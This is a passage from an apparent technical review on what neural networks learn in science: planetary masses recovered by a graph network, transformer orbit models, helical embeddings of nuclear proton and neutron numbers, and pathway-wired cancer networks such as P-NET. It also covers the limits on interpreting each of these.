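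Some theory covers finite samples. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) replaces an exact condition from the unlimited-data proof with one that holds approximately at the observed points, and bounds the resulting error in the latents. Earlier finite-sample work on contrastive learning had mostly bounded errors in later classification tasks, which can be small even if the latents are mixed. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) relates the trained network's error to the error in the latents, and uses this to derive how many samples are needed. Its guarantee requires the auxiliary variable to change the latents' distributions enough, however large the sample.

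In the rotation example, winter variances of 4 and 1 give the mixed latents a correlation of 0.6, which is detectable at two standard errors with about a dozen independent observations. If the variances are 1.1 and 1, the correlation is only 0.048, and detecting it takes about 1,800. Ten years of daily data from the slow water store in the first section amount to about 180 independent points for estimating a correlation, enough to detect the rotation only if one variance is at least 35% larger than the other. This case is unusually easy because the only unknown is a single angle, whereas a network that must learn a nonlinear encoder from the same record can fit the data in far more ways.

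## Planetary masses learned from orbits

A network is more likely to learn a physical quantity if its design gives that quantity a definite role. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) built a network with one adjustable number for each body in the solar system and trained it to predict how the bodies accelerate. The learned numbers were close to the true masses, except for bodies whose gravity barely affects the others.

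### One number for each body

The data covered 31 bodies: the Sun, the eight planets and the 22 moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg. The researchers took positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from NASA's HORIZONS service. They trained the network on the 30 years from 1980 and validated it on the next three. Saturn completes about one orbit in 30 years, and Uranus and Neptune complete only part of one.

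NASA calculates the orbits in HORIZONS by fitting a solar-system model, which already includes gravity, to observations. The masses and orbits are those of a real system, but the data are much cleaner than the raw observations behind them.

The model is a graph network, which represents each body as a node and each of the 465 pairs of bodies as an edge. For each pair, a neural network f takes the displacement r_ij between the bodies and their adjustable numbers v_i and v_j, and returns an interaction vector. The predicted acceleration of body i is

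a_i = (1/v_i) Σ_j f(v_i, v_j, r_ij).

Lemos and colleagues built several physical assumptions into this design:

- Newton's second law: dividing by v_i gives it the role of mass in F = ma.
- Newton's third law: the network calculates one vector per pair and gives the second body its exact negative.
- Symmetry under shifts: f receives only displacements, so the position of the whole system does not matter.
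- Symmetry under rotations: the researchers rotated the data at random during training, which encourages this symmetry but does not guarantee it.

The design also assumes that forces add together and that each body's number never changes. The researchers set the Sun's number to 1, so the model had to learn the function f and the other 30 numbers during training.

### Searching for a formula

The trained network predicted accelerations with a mean squared relative error of about 0.2%, which corresponds to a typical error of 4% or 5%. Its simulated orbits drifted from the true ones after several months.

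The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. They gave the search program 500 samples of the network's forces, along with the displacements, distances and learned masses. It could combine these inputs only by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and it scored each formula by how much accuracy it gained for its extra complexity. After more than 100 million candidates, the best was

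**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³.

This is Newton's law of gravitation, with a force of size GM₁M₂/r².

Symbolic regression tests whether the learned numbers can be read as masses, because it shows how they enter the force. If a number merely identified a body, there would be no reason to expect it to appear as a simple factor. However, the regression is fitted to the network's output rather than to the planets' motion, so the formula must be tested separately against the orbits. In that test, it followed the true orbits more closely than the network had.

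Lemos and colleagues then replaced f with the formula and fitted the masses again. The mean error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the simulated orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the true masses.

The paper does not specify whether these percentages refer to the masses or to their logarithms, which the network used internally. The difference is large. Earth's mass, for example, is 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's, which has a base-10 logarithm of −5.52. An error of 1.6% in that logarithm would mean an error of about 23% in the mass, and an error of 9.1% would put the mass off by a factor of about three. Logarithms seem more likely, since the average includes bodies whose masses the researchers consider impossible to estimate accurately.

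### Which masses the orbits determine

Under Newton's law, the acceleration of body i is

**a**_i = Σ_j G m_j **r**_ij/r_ij³,

where **r**_ij points from body i to body j. Masses appear only in the products Gm_j, so doubling every mass and halving G changes no acceleration. The water store in the first section had the same freedom of scale. Setting the Sun's number to 1 removes it, but the other masses are then fractions of the Sun's mass. Converting them to kilograms requires a laboratory measurement of G.

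The third law is what makes the other numbers masses. Without it, the network could give each body an arbitrary number v_i and learn the interaction

f = v_i G m_j **r**_ij/r_ij³,

using v_j only as a label for looking up the true mass m_j. Dividing by v_i would give the right accelerations, whatever the numbers were. If the two forces in a pair must be equal and opposite, then v_i m_j = v_j m_i. The ratio v_i/m_i is therefore the same for every body, and only the common scale remains free.

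For example, the Earth's pull accelerates the Moon by 2.70 mm/s², and the Moon's pull accelerates the Earth by 0.0332 mm/s². The two forces are equal in size, so the Earth's mass must be 2.70/0.0332, or about 81, times the Moon's.

A body's own mass m_i does not appear in the equation for its acceleration, so its orbit contains almost no information about its mass. The mass can be inferred only from the body's pull on other bodies. Even at their closest, Mercury's pull on Venus is about a millionth of the Sun's, far too weak for a network with errors of a few percent to detect.

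Errors in the learned masses tended to be larger for bodies with less gravitational influence. Lemos and colleagues single out the poor estimates for Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and Mars, whose moons were too small for the data set. Estimates were also poor for the light moons Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid. Across all bodies, the correlation between a body's gravitational influence and the error in its mass was −0.64 on a logarithmic scale. It strengthened to −0.87 after the refit, as expected if the formula removed the errors caused by an imperfect force law and left those caused by missing information.

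Accurate orbits do not confirm the poorly determined masses, since changing Nereid's mass would hardly alter any orbit in the data. The researchers caution that the spread between the ten training runs shows only where training stopped, so it does not measure the uncertainty in the masses either. A better estimate requires measuring the body's pull on another object. Astronomers obtained an accurate mass for Mercury, for example, from its effect on the path of the Mariner 10 spacecraft.

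### Messages that match forces

The method grew out of earlier work on simulated particles. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) first showed that the vectors passed between nodes, called messages, could match the true forces. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues examined when this happens. They simulated four or eight particles under several force laws and trained graph networks to predict the accelerations. Unlike the solar-system model, these networks received the masses as inputs and had to learn to turn the summed messages into an acceleration.

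How well the messages could be predicted from the true forces depended largely on the number of components in each message. The table gives the R² for predicting the messages from a linear combination of the true force components, in two dimensions. For the networks with 100-component messages, the researchers tested the two components that varied most.

| Simulated force | 100 components | 2 components | 100, with a penalty on message size | 100, with a penalty like SciNet's |
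|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity-like, 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| Gravity-like, 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |

A short argument explains the second column. With two components there is no room for anything except the force, so the sum of the messages must be a function of the net force. Suppose that one neighbour's force changes by δ. The change in its message cannot depend on the other neighbours, but the net force before the change does depend on them. The message must therefore change by the same amount wherever the net force started, which is possible only if

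message = A × force + b,

with a constant matrix A and a constant vector b. With 100 components, the messages can carry other information for the next layer to process, so the argument fails.

The matrix A can still depend on the mass of the receiving particle, because the layer that calculates its acceleration also knows that mass. One formula that Cranmer and colleagues recovered for gravity in three dimensions was

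message ≈ (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) m₂/r³,

where m₂ is the mass of the sending particle. The receiver's mass is missing, so this message is proportional to the acceleration that the neighbour causes, not to the force. The solar-system model excludes this alternative because accelerations, unlike forces, are not equal and opposite.

Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to which messages matched the forces. Networks trained with a penalty on message size predicted best in most cases, but their messages for electric charges had almost no linear relation to the force. The two-component networks predicted less well in the training time allowed.

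Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem without a known formula, the density of matter around simulated dark matter haloes. On the densest 20% of haloes, which they withheld from training, the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the error of a formula extracted from the network rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. This is good evidence that the formula captured something general, but not that its terms are causes. A version without halo masses used relative speeds instead, which the researchers interpret as a stand-in for mass.

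### Accurate orbits without a force law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes a network trained on far more data, with almost no built-in physics. The data were 10 million simulated planetary systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next position from all the earlier ones. The network had 109 million parameters, and its R² on new systems was above 0.9999.

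To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it further on a small number of known forces and examined its predictions for the rest. They expected a network that already represented masses, positions and velocities to need few examples. When they supplied 1% of the force vectors for the solar system's eight planets, the network predicted the other 99% poorly.

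They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass, which never exceeded 0.001 solar masses, this expression is nearly constant. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so such a result is better understood as a failure to find any simple relationship than as a law the network had learned.

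As a control, the researchers made predictions directly from the true masses, positions and velocities by averaging the two most similar labelled examples. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law in all five samples. This shows that symbolic regression can work when the predictions are good, but not that the orbits contain enough information to determine the masses.

The orbits contain little information about the planets' masses. The simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, so a planet's mass could affect little besides its own orbital period, and that by at most about 0.1%. Yet the force on a planet is proportional to its mass. The researchers partly compensated by including two known forces from every test system in the training data, so the model only had to predict how the force changes with distance.

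Missing information about mass cannot explain the whole failure. The researchers had scaled the solar-system vectors so that the longest vector in each orbit had length 1, which removes the planet's mass. But they also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where the relative sizes of the two orbits give the ratio of the masses and the period gives their sum. Symbolic regression still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁e^(−r).

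### Objections and later experiments

The main objection is that further training can destroy what it is supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbital experiment but left the network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to one of its layers. On 50 test sets from outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 when the whole network was trained further. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45. The researchers also found that all the stars in the further training data had the same mass, which could have led the network to discard useful information.

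These results weaken the conclusion that the network contained nothing like a force, but they do not show that it had learned Newton's law. For a given star, the strength of gravity depends only on a planet's position, which the network must represent to predict orbits. A probe might therefore compute the force from a rich representation of position, and the comparison does not include an untrained network. The probe's average error was 24.5%, and its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4. The formula extracted from it was a 1/r² term plus an unexplained remainder, whereas Newton's law is a single product that includes both masses.

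*From Kepler to Newton* traces part of the failure to the bins. The network starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it has to learn that neighbouring bins are close together in space. Even after training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only about 0.86. The researchers therefore replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up.

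What the new network represented depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, a linear probe recovered the shape of the orbital ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the pattern reversed, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999. The equation of motion suggests why. For a short time step Δt,

**r**_{t+1} ≈ 2**r**_t − **r**_{t−1} + **a**_t Δt²,

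so a network that has only two positions must work out the acceleration. With a longer record, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. The longer record also gave more accurate long-range forecasts, so the best predictor was not the network with the clearest representation of force.

The network given two positions did not have to learn a mass either, because every simulated star had the same mass, which made acceleration a fixed function of position. If the masses had varied, the network would have needed at least three positions to measure the strength of the star's pull, since two give only the planet's location and velocity.

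In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins but added physical structure. They used positions relative to the star and trained the network to predict how its internal values change. These changes raised the average cosine of the angle between predicted and true force directions from 0.337 to 0.544, where 1 is perfect. That corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, still a large error for a force that always points at the star. The force's direction does not depend on mass, and the researchers leave the relation between mass and the size of the force to further tests.

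### The assumptions that made the difference

| | Lemos and colleagues | *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One real system, 30 years | 10 million simulated systems |
| Recorded positions | About 16 million | About 10 billion |
| Quantity predicted | Acceleration | Next position |
| Pulls between planets | Present in the data | Left out |
| Place for mass | One constant per body | None |
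| Newton's second and third laws | Built in | Not built in |
| Form of the force law | Learned correctly | Not recovered |

The transformer had about 600 times as many positions, but even more would not have revealed the planetary masses, because the masses left almost no trace in the orbits. In the solar-system data, by contrast, moons and planets pull on each other, and Newton's third law allows mass ratios to be inferred from those pulls. SciNet's planetary angles also depended on a restriction the researchers chose, a constant weekly step.

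No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so their separate contributions are uncertain. The particle simulations suggest that a model can learn something proportional to the force on a given particle without Newton's second and third laws, as long as the messages are summed and have no spare components. In those simulations, however, the model was given the masses. When the masses are unknown, more orbits cannot replace the third law, because without it any set of distinct numbers used as masses could produce the same accelerations.

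## Number embeddings learned from atomic nuclei

The solar-system network had one adjustable number for each body, and its equations used that number as a mass. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, built much less physics into their network. They gave every number of protons and every number of neutrons its own vector, trained the network to predict the properties of atomic nuclei, and then looked for patterns in the vectors. They found a helix, which they interpreted as a geometric version of a well-known formula in nuclear physics. However, some of this pattern would appear in almost any set of vectors that changes smoothly from one number to the next.

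### The nuclei and the network

A nucleus contains Z protons and N neutrons. Its binding energy is the energy needed to separate them all, typically about 8 MeV (million electronvolts) per particle. The data set covered 3,363 nuclei with up to 118 protons and 178 neutrons. The network learned to predict up to ten quantities: the binding energy, the charge radius, six energies for removing a particle or for radioactive decay, and Z and N.

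The network looks up a vector for each value of Z and N instead of receiving them as numbers. For iron-56, it combines the vectors for 26 protons and 30 neutrons with a vector for the quantity it has to predict. The vectors start out random, so the network has to learn from the data that 26 comes between 25 and 27. There are only 118 proton vectors and 179 neutron vectors, 297 in total. On average, each proton vector depends on about 28 nuclei.

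Kitouni and colleagues trained on between 10% and 90% of the nuclei, in steps of 10%, with three random seeds for each split, and tested on the rest. A held-out nucleus usually shares its Z and its N with nuclei in the training set, so the test covers new combinations of vectors the model has already trained. It does not cover new elements, because their vectors would have no training data. Some of the 3,363 values are estimates that the data's compilers made partly by extending smooth trends in the measured masses, so the data may be smoother than the true values.

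An earlier version of the network, described in *NuCLR* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2023), predicted the binding energies of nuclei withheld from training with a typical error of 0.13 MeV. The researchers trained 100 models, withholding a different 1% of the nuclei from each. They also removed the separation energies of neighbouring nuclei. A separation energy is the energy needed to remove one particle, so adding it to the binding energy of the lighter nucleus gives the withheld binding energy exactly.

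In the 2024 study, learning all the quantities together improved the predictions for each one, with half the data held out. Unless the researchers again removed the neighbours' separation energies, part of that gain could come from this shortcut.

### The liquid-drop formula

For comparison, Kitouni and colleagues used a formula that treats the nucleus as a drop of dense liquid. It is called the semi-empirical mass formula because physicists fit its coefficients to data. With A = Z + N and commonly used coefficients, it gives the following values for iron-56.

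| Term | Form | Reason | Iron-56 (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | a_V A | Each particle binds to its neighbours | +885 |
| Surface | −a_S A^(2/3) | Particles at the surface have fewer neighbours | −268 |
| Coulomb | −a_C Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) | Protons repel each other | −121 |
| Asymmetry | −a_A (N − Z)²/A | Unequal numbers force particles into higher energy levels | −7 |
| Pairing | positive if Z and N are both even, negative if both are odd, otherwise zero | Particles of the same kind form pairs | +2 |

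The sum is 491 MeV, and the measured value is 492 MeV. The formula is less accurate when the number of protons or neutrons is near a magic number (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126). Protons and neutrons fill separate shells, somewhat as electrons do in atoms, and a nucleus with a full shell is unusually stable.

### The helix

The researchers used principal component analysis (PCA) to visualize vectors with hundreds or thousands of components. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first three directions give a three-dimensional picture of the vectors.

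In this picture, the neutron vectors lay along a helix in numerical order, and the proton vectors formed a similar one. Moving along the axis steadily raised the predicted binding energy, as the volume term does. Another component separated even numbers from odd ones, and the researchers linked this separation to pairing.

They also applied PCA to the network's last hidden layer and searched for the physical term that best matched each component. The leading component matched the volume term and another matched the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern and matched a nuclear shell correction that the liquid-drop formula lacks.

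The name "volume" is less certain than the other two. If A is spread evenly from zero to its maximum, the correlation between A and A^(2/3) is 0.992, so a component that matches the volume term also matches the negative of the surface term. Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams studied a simplified version of the network in *The DNA of nuclear models* (2025) and found that the leading component of the last hidden layer follows the liquid-drop formula as a whole. The network may therefore never separate the volume term from the surface term.

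### Removing and reshaping parts of the embedding

To test whether the network uses the leading components, Kitouni and colleagues set all the others to zero and passed the result through the remaining layers. Relatively few components recovered most of the accuracy, which they took as evidence that the components are meaningful.

The test shows that the network relies on those components, but many shapes other than a helix would give a similar result. Each vector only has to identify its number for the later layers. If the vectors lie along any smooth curve, a few components can hold most of that information.

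The researchers then fitted a helix to the vectors and changed its shape. The fitted position for the number t was

R[cos(2πft + φ)**u** + sin(2πft + φ)**v**] + Pt**a** + **r**₀,

where R is the radius, f the frequency, φ the starting angle and P the rise per step. The unit vector **a** points along the axis, **u** and **v** are perpendicular to it, and **r**₀ is the origin. They fed the altered vectors back into the network and plotted its predictions:

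- Making the helix 20% longer or shorter shifted the predictions up or down by a roughly constant amount, relative to A.
- Making the radius 50% larger or smaller sharpened or flattened the arch-shaped curve of binding energy against N or Z, as a change in the asymmetry coefficient would.
- Doubling the frequency produced two arches instead of one.

These are interventions on the embedding, so they are better evidence than a resemblance between two plots. They show that the radius affects the arch, but not that the radius equals the asymmetry coefficient. The researchers judged the effects by eye and wrote that the full picture was "not completely clear yet". They also fitted the stretch of the curve that looked most like a helix, which in the clearest example covered 40 to 120 neutrons and 25 to 80 protons.

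That example came from a network trained on the output of the liquid-drop formula, which gave a cleaner helix than real data did. The formula has no term for nuclear shells, so shells cannot explain that helix. In 2023, Kitouni and colleagues had described each turn of the helix as one nuclear shell, although they called the interpretation ongoing work.

### Waves from any smooth order

Suppose that the similarity between the vectors for two numbers i and j depends only on how far apart the numbers are. The covariance between them is then c(j − i), where c is the same function everywhere along the sequence. PCA looks for patterns that this covariance matrix changes only by a constant factor. A wave is such a pattern. Because c(m) = c(−m), the sine terms cancel, leaving

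Σ_j c(j − i) cos(ωj) = [Σ_m c(m) cos(ωm)] cos(ωi).

The factor in square brackets does not depend on i, so the wave keeps its shape. If the similarity falls off gradually with distance, slow waves have the largest factors and become the leading components. The result is exact for numbers arranged in a ring and approximate for numbers in a long line.

In a random walk, for example, each vector equals the previous one plus a random step, so the data contain no cycle. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk in many dimensions, the position on component k after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or about 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three components. The position on the first component moves steadily from one end to the other,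 while the position on the second goes down and back up. Plotting the two against each other produces a horseshoe.

Scientists have misinterpreted waves like these before. In *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens (2008) examined maps that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of particular human migrations. They simulated populations on a square grid with the same migration rate everywhere, so the data contained no special migration. In ten independent simulations, the first two principal components were gradients at right angles to each other, and the next ones were usually saddles and mounds.

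Waves can also come from small differences in timing. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that smooth signals with small shifts produce oscillating components even if none of the signals oscillates. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains why. If neuron i responds with a single bump z that arrives slightly early, by τ_i, then

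z(t + τ_i) ≈ z(t) + τ_i z′(t).

PCA treats the slope z′ as a separate component, although z′ comes from the same bump. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that plots of such components against one another often look interpretable.

### What smoothness can explain in the nuclear embedding

| Finding | Could smoothness alone produce it? |
|---|---|
| Numbers in order along the first component | Yes, once neighbouring numbers have similar vectors |
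| Slow waves in the next components | Yes |
| A helix with several even turns | Unlikely |
| A split between even and odd numbers | No |
| Steps at the magic numbers | No |
| Changed predictions after stretching the helix | No |

The vectors started out random, so the similarity between neighbouring numbers comes from training. PCA adds the waves, but only after the network has learned the numbers' order.

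A regular helix is harder to explain with a random walk, because it needs two waves of the same frequency, a quarter of a turn apart, and the random walk gives each component its own frequency. Kitouni and colleagues make a similar argument, and point to the even–odd split as structure that noise would not produce. The split is good evidence that the network learned about pairing, but not that the helix is meaningful. Two waves of different frequencies can also resemble a turn of a helix over a short stretch, so the choice of stretch matters.

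The magic numbers are the clearest exception to the smoothness explanation. If similarity depends only on distance, all positions along the sequence are equivalent, so nothing distinguishes 50 or 82 from other numbers. The staircase must therefore come from the data. A smooth order alone also can't explain the even–odd split, which reverses at every step.

The helix appeared when binding energy was among the quantities the network had to predict, and never otherwise. Other targets also put the numbers partly in order, so if smoothness alone were responsible for the helix, one would expect it to appear for some of those targets too.

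### Seeds, training data and weight decay

The number of training nuclei strongly affects how far the findings can be trusted. In experiments using 10% to 90% of the data, every model fitted its training nuclei to within tens of keV (thousandths of an MeV), but the models that predicted new nuclei badly had less orderly vectors and a weaker even–odd split. The researchers therefore could not tell from a good training fit whether the embedding had any of the structure they wanted to interpret.

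The researchers suggest that order is a sign that a model generalizes well. But their comparison groups models by the amount of training data, and more data could improve order and predictions separately. It remains unclear whether order predicts accuracy among models trained on the same amount of data.

They list the helix among the common properties of models that generalize well, but their scores across seeds measure only order and parity. Even a helix that appeared with every seed could be an artefact, since the ten genetic simulations also agreed with one another.

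When trained without weight decay, the penalty on large weights, the network predicted held-out nuclei about as well, and its vectors still formed a continuous curve, but not a helix. This result held across seeds. Kitouni and colleagues explain that a circle around zero keeps the vectors short while leaving enough distance between neighbours. The helix is therefore one of several ways to store the information needed for prediction, and weight decay favours it.

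### The double helix and the asymmetry term

Richardson and colleagues offered a physical reason for the circles. Their network predicted only binding energy, and its proton and neutron vectors formed two intertwined helices. The asymmetry term depends on (Z − N)², which stays the same if both numbers increase equally. A pattern that encodes the difference can therefore repeat along the axis.

A circle can supply the square. If Z and N lie at angles ωZ and ωN on a circle of radius R, the squared distance between them is

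2R²[1 − cos ω(Z − N)] ≈ R²ω²(Z − N)².

If one turn covers 80 numbers, the approximation is within about 5% for a difference of 10, but for a difference of 30 the squared distance is 39% too small. Later layers would have to correct for this, or the network could shift one helix relative to the other.

The two helices were not mirror images. The researchers attributed this to the fact that protons repel each other and neutrons do not. When they trained a model on simulated nuclei in which protons and neutrons behave alike, the double helix became symmetric, which supports their explanation.

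Work on language models has found similar shapes for similar reasons. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that word vectors form waves under PCA if the chance that two words occur together depends only on the distance between their meanings. For the months of the year, this distance is the time between them, and the vectors form a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

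The physical and artefact explanations of the helix therefore overlap, because both rely on a dependence on differences alone. The helix is evidence that the network has found such a dependence in binding energy, but many formulas besides the asymmetry term have it.

### A rule that works without the network

The most useful result of the 2025 study came from smaller components in the last hidden layer. Most were approximately a function of Z plus a separate function of N:

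correction ≈ F_Z(Z) + F_N(N).

Jaffe and colleagues had derived this rule in 1969 from patterns in measured energies. It implies that neighbours with the same number of protons (Z) or neutrons (N) should help to estimate an unknown nucleus. For example, a nucleus with 50 protons and 70 neutrons shares F_Z with the one that has 50 and 71, but shares neither function with the one that has 51 and 71. Richardson and colleagues tested this on measured nuclei and found that neighbours with the same Z or N improved the estimates, but diagonal neighbours, which differ in both, did not.

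They then applied the rule to WS4, a leading physics model with a typical error of 0.28 MeV. Corrections from neighbours with the same Z or N lowered the error to 0.16 MeV, and a regression on all nearby nuclei lowered it below 0.12 MeV. This is stronger evidence than any resemblance between components and formulas, because the rule improved predictions without the network. The rule needs measured neighbours, so it cannot be used far from the known nuclei.

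### Other nuclear models with learned numbers

*Physics-structured cooperative neural network for baseline-free nuclear mass modeling* (Zai, Cheng and Zhang, 2026) uses a network with a built-in additive rule. The network has one learned number for each Z and one for each N, along with a smooth branch, a grid for regional patterns and a branch that depends on whether Z and N are even. The learned numbers have kinks at the major magic numbers.

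Zai and colleagues point out that training fixes only the sum of the branches. For example, adding 5 + 2Z MeV to the proton numbers and subtracting it from the smooth branch changes no prediction. The level and slope of the learned numbers therefore have no physical meaning on their own. The kink at Z = 50, measured as

e(51) − 2e(50) + e(49),

does not change under this shift. A smooth branch would also find it hard to absorb a sharp kink, so the kinks are safer to interpret.

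Removing the even–odd branch raised the error from 0.237 to 1.257 MeV on nuclei known by 2016, most of which were in the training set. The model relies on that branch, but it could have stored much of the pairing effect elsewhere, because the pairing term can be written as a sum of separate contributions from the proton and neutron numbers. If each even number contributes +½ and each odd number −½, the sum has the required pattern of +1 when both are even, −1 when both are odd and 0 otherwise.

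The model's error was 0.419 MeV on randomly held-out nuclei and 0.728 MeV on 122 nuclei that physicists measured later. The first figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers also used those nuclei to choose which version of the model to keep. An unstructured network of the same size had an error of 1.232 MeV on the newly measured nuclei, so the built-in structure helped where data were missing.

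*Optimizing artificial neural networks for dipole strength predictions in light nuclei* (2026) uses a three-number vector for each Z and averages the distances between vectors over 100 trained models. Distances are a sensible choice because they do not change if training rotates the embedding. Elements with similar Z lie close together, and the distance generally grows with the difference in Z. PCA produces waves from this kind of order, so a curve in those vectors would need further evidence before anyone interpreted it as a physical quantity. The paper also notes that an element's vector is less well determined if its measurements cover a narrower range of energies.

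*Toward the Centennial of Wigner's Supermultiplet Symmetry* (2026) describes a network that does without such vectors and instead learns the coefficients of a fixed formula as functions of Z and N. As researchers removed training data, its accuracy fell more gradually than that of two standard networks. The review calls the network intrinsically interpretable because one can see how much each term contributes. But coefficients that vary from nucleus to nucleus can compensate for one another, as the daily parameters of the hybrid river models did, so different sets of contributions may produce the same binding energies.

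## Pathway nodes in cancer networks

The researchers who studied atomic nuclei had to name the patterns in their network after training it, but cancer researchers often assign names beforehand. They use a database of biological pathways, such as Reactome or KEGG, to build a network in which each hidden node represents one gene or one pathway. A pathway is a set of genes whose products work together in the cell, for example to repair DNA. A gene's node connects to a pathway's node only if the database lists the gene as a member of that pathway.

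Researchers call these networks biologically informed or visible neural networks. Leaving out most connections reduces the number of weights, which helps when a study has measured thousands of genes in only a few hundred patients. As with the named water stores in hybrid river models, a node can stop representing the pathway it is named after during training, so the network can be harder to interpret than the names make it seem.

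### How P-NET is wired

*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang et al., 2021) introduced P-NET, one of the best-known of these networks. It predicts whether a prostate cancer is primary, or metastatic and resistant to treatment. The data came from 1,013 tumours, 680 primary and 333 resistant. Each gene's node takes three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, amplified (present in extra copies) or deleted. The gene nodes feed five layers containing 3,007 Reactome pathways, ordered from the most specific to the most general.

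Each layer computes

y = tanh[(M ∗ W)ᵀx + b],

where x holds the previous layer's values, W the weights and b a constant for each node. The mask M has a 1 for every connection in Reactome and a 0 everywhere else, and ∗ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Training can change the weight of a permitted connection but cannot create a new one. P-NET has about 71,000 weights, whereas a fully connected network with the same nodes would have more than 270 million. That still leaves about 88 weights for each tumour in the training set.

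On test patients, P-NET had an AUC of 0.93, meaning it had a 93% chance of scoring a randomly chosen metastatic tumour higher than a randomly chosen primary one. In two other groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of the primary tumours and 80% of the metastatic ones. Patients whose primary tumours it misclassified as resistant were more likely to have a biochemical recurrence, a rise in a blood marker after treatment. P-NET also outperformed a dense network with the same number of weights, and the difference was significant with training sets of up to 500 patients.

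### What the wiring guarantees

Gene nodes are easier to interpret than pathway nodes. The node for the gene AR depends only on AR's three inputs. A pathway node combines many genes, using weights learned in training. If the weight is 2 for AR and 0.01 for each of 30 other genes, the node responds almost entirely to AR, whatever pathway it is named after. In addition, P-NET's inputs describe damage to DNA, which is different from how active a pathway is in the cell.

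Overlap between pathways adds an ambiguity. In PASNet, an earlier network with one pathway layer, each gene belongs to 6.5 pathways on average, according to Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*. Suppose that a gene with value g belongs to pathways A and B, with weights w_A and w_B, and that the output reads the two nodes with weights u_A and u_B. For small values, where tanh is nearly linear, the gene's total effect on the output is

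(u_A w_A + u_B w_B)g.

The training data constrain the sum in brackets, but not how it is split between A and B. Two training runs could make the same predictions even if one attributes the whole effect to A and the other attributes it to B. The other genes in each pathway constrain the split only if they also affect the outcome.

### Importance scores and a gene in the laboratory

Elmarakeby and colleagues ranked the nodes with DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference input and divides the difference among the nodes in a layer. They added up each node's scores over the test patients and took the absolute value. The result estimates how much the predictions rely on a node. In the terms of the first section, it is evidence of use, but not evidence that the node corresponds to a pathway's activity.

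The highest-ranked genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known to drive prostate cancer, and less expected genes such as MDM4 and FGFR1. Cell-cycle checkpoints and gene regulation by TP53 were among the pathways that stood out. The researchers studied MDM4 further. Its protein inhibits p53, the tumour-suppressing protein that TP53 encodes.

An earlier experiment had made prostate cancer cells overproduce proteins from a library of 17,255 gene sequences. Overproducing MDM4 was associated with resistance to enzalutamide, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. Elmarakeby's team then disabled MDM4 in four prostate cancer cell lines, and cell viability fell by about 50–80% after 12 days. A drug that blocks the MDM4 protein and the related MDM2 had a stronger effect on cells with normal TP53 than on those with mutated TP53.

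These experiments are good evidence that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer cells, but weaker evidence about the pathway nodes, because they tested a gene. A simple count would also have drawn attention to MDM4, since strong amplification of it was far more common in resistant tumours than in primary ones (p < 0.00001). The researchers did not disable any low-ranked genes for comparison, so the experiments cannot show how often a high rank leads to a real target.

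### Fifty retrainings

The published ranking came from a network trained with a single random seed. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times with different starting weights. All the retrained networks predicted about as well as the original. Many nodes kept similar importance scores, but a significant number did not. In the fifth and sixth layers, the node that ranked first in the published network came second in the retrained ones.

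The same test gave much worse results for DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. Correlations between the importance scores of different copies ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so in the worst case one copy's scores were almost exactly the reverse of another's. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biologically informed models and found only one whose developers had trained replicates.

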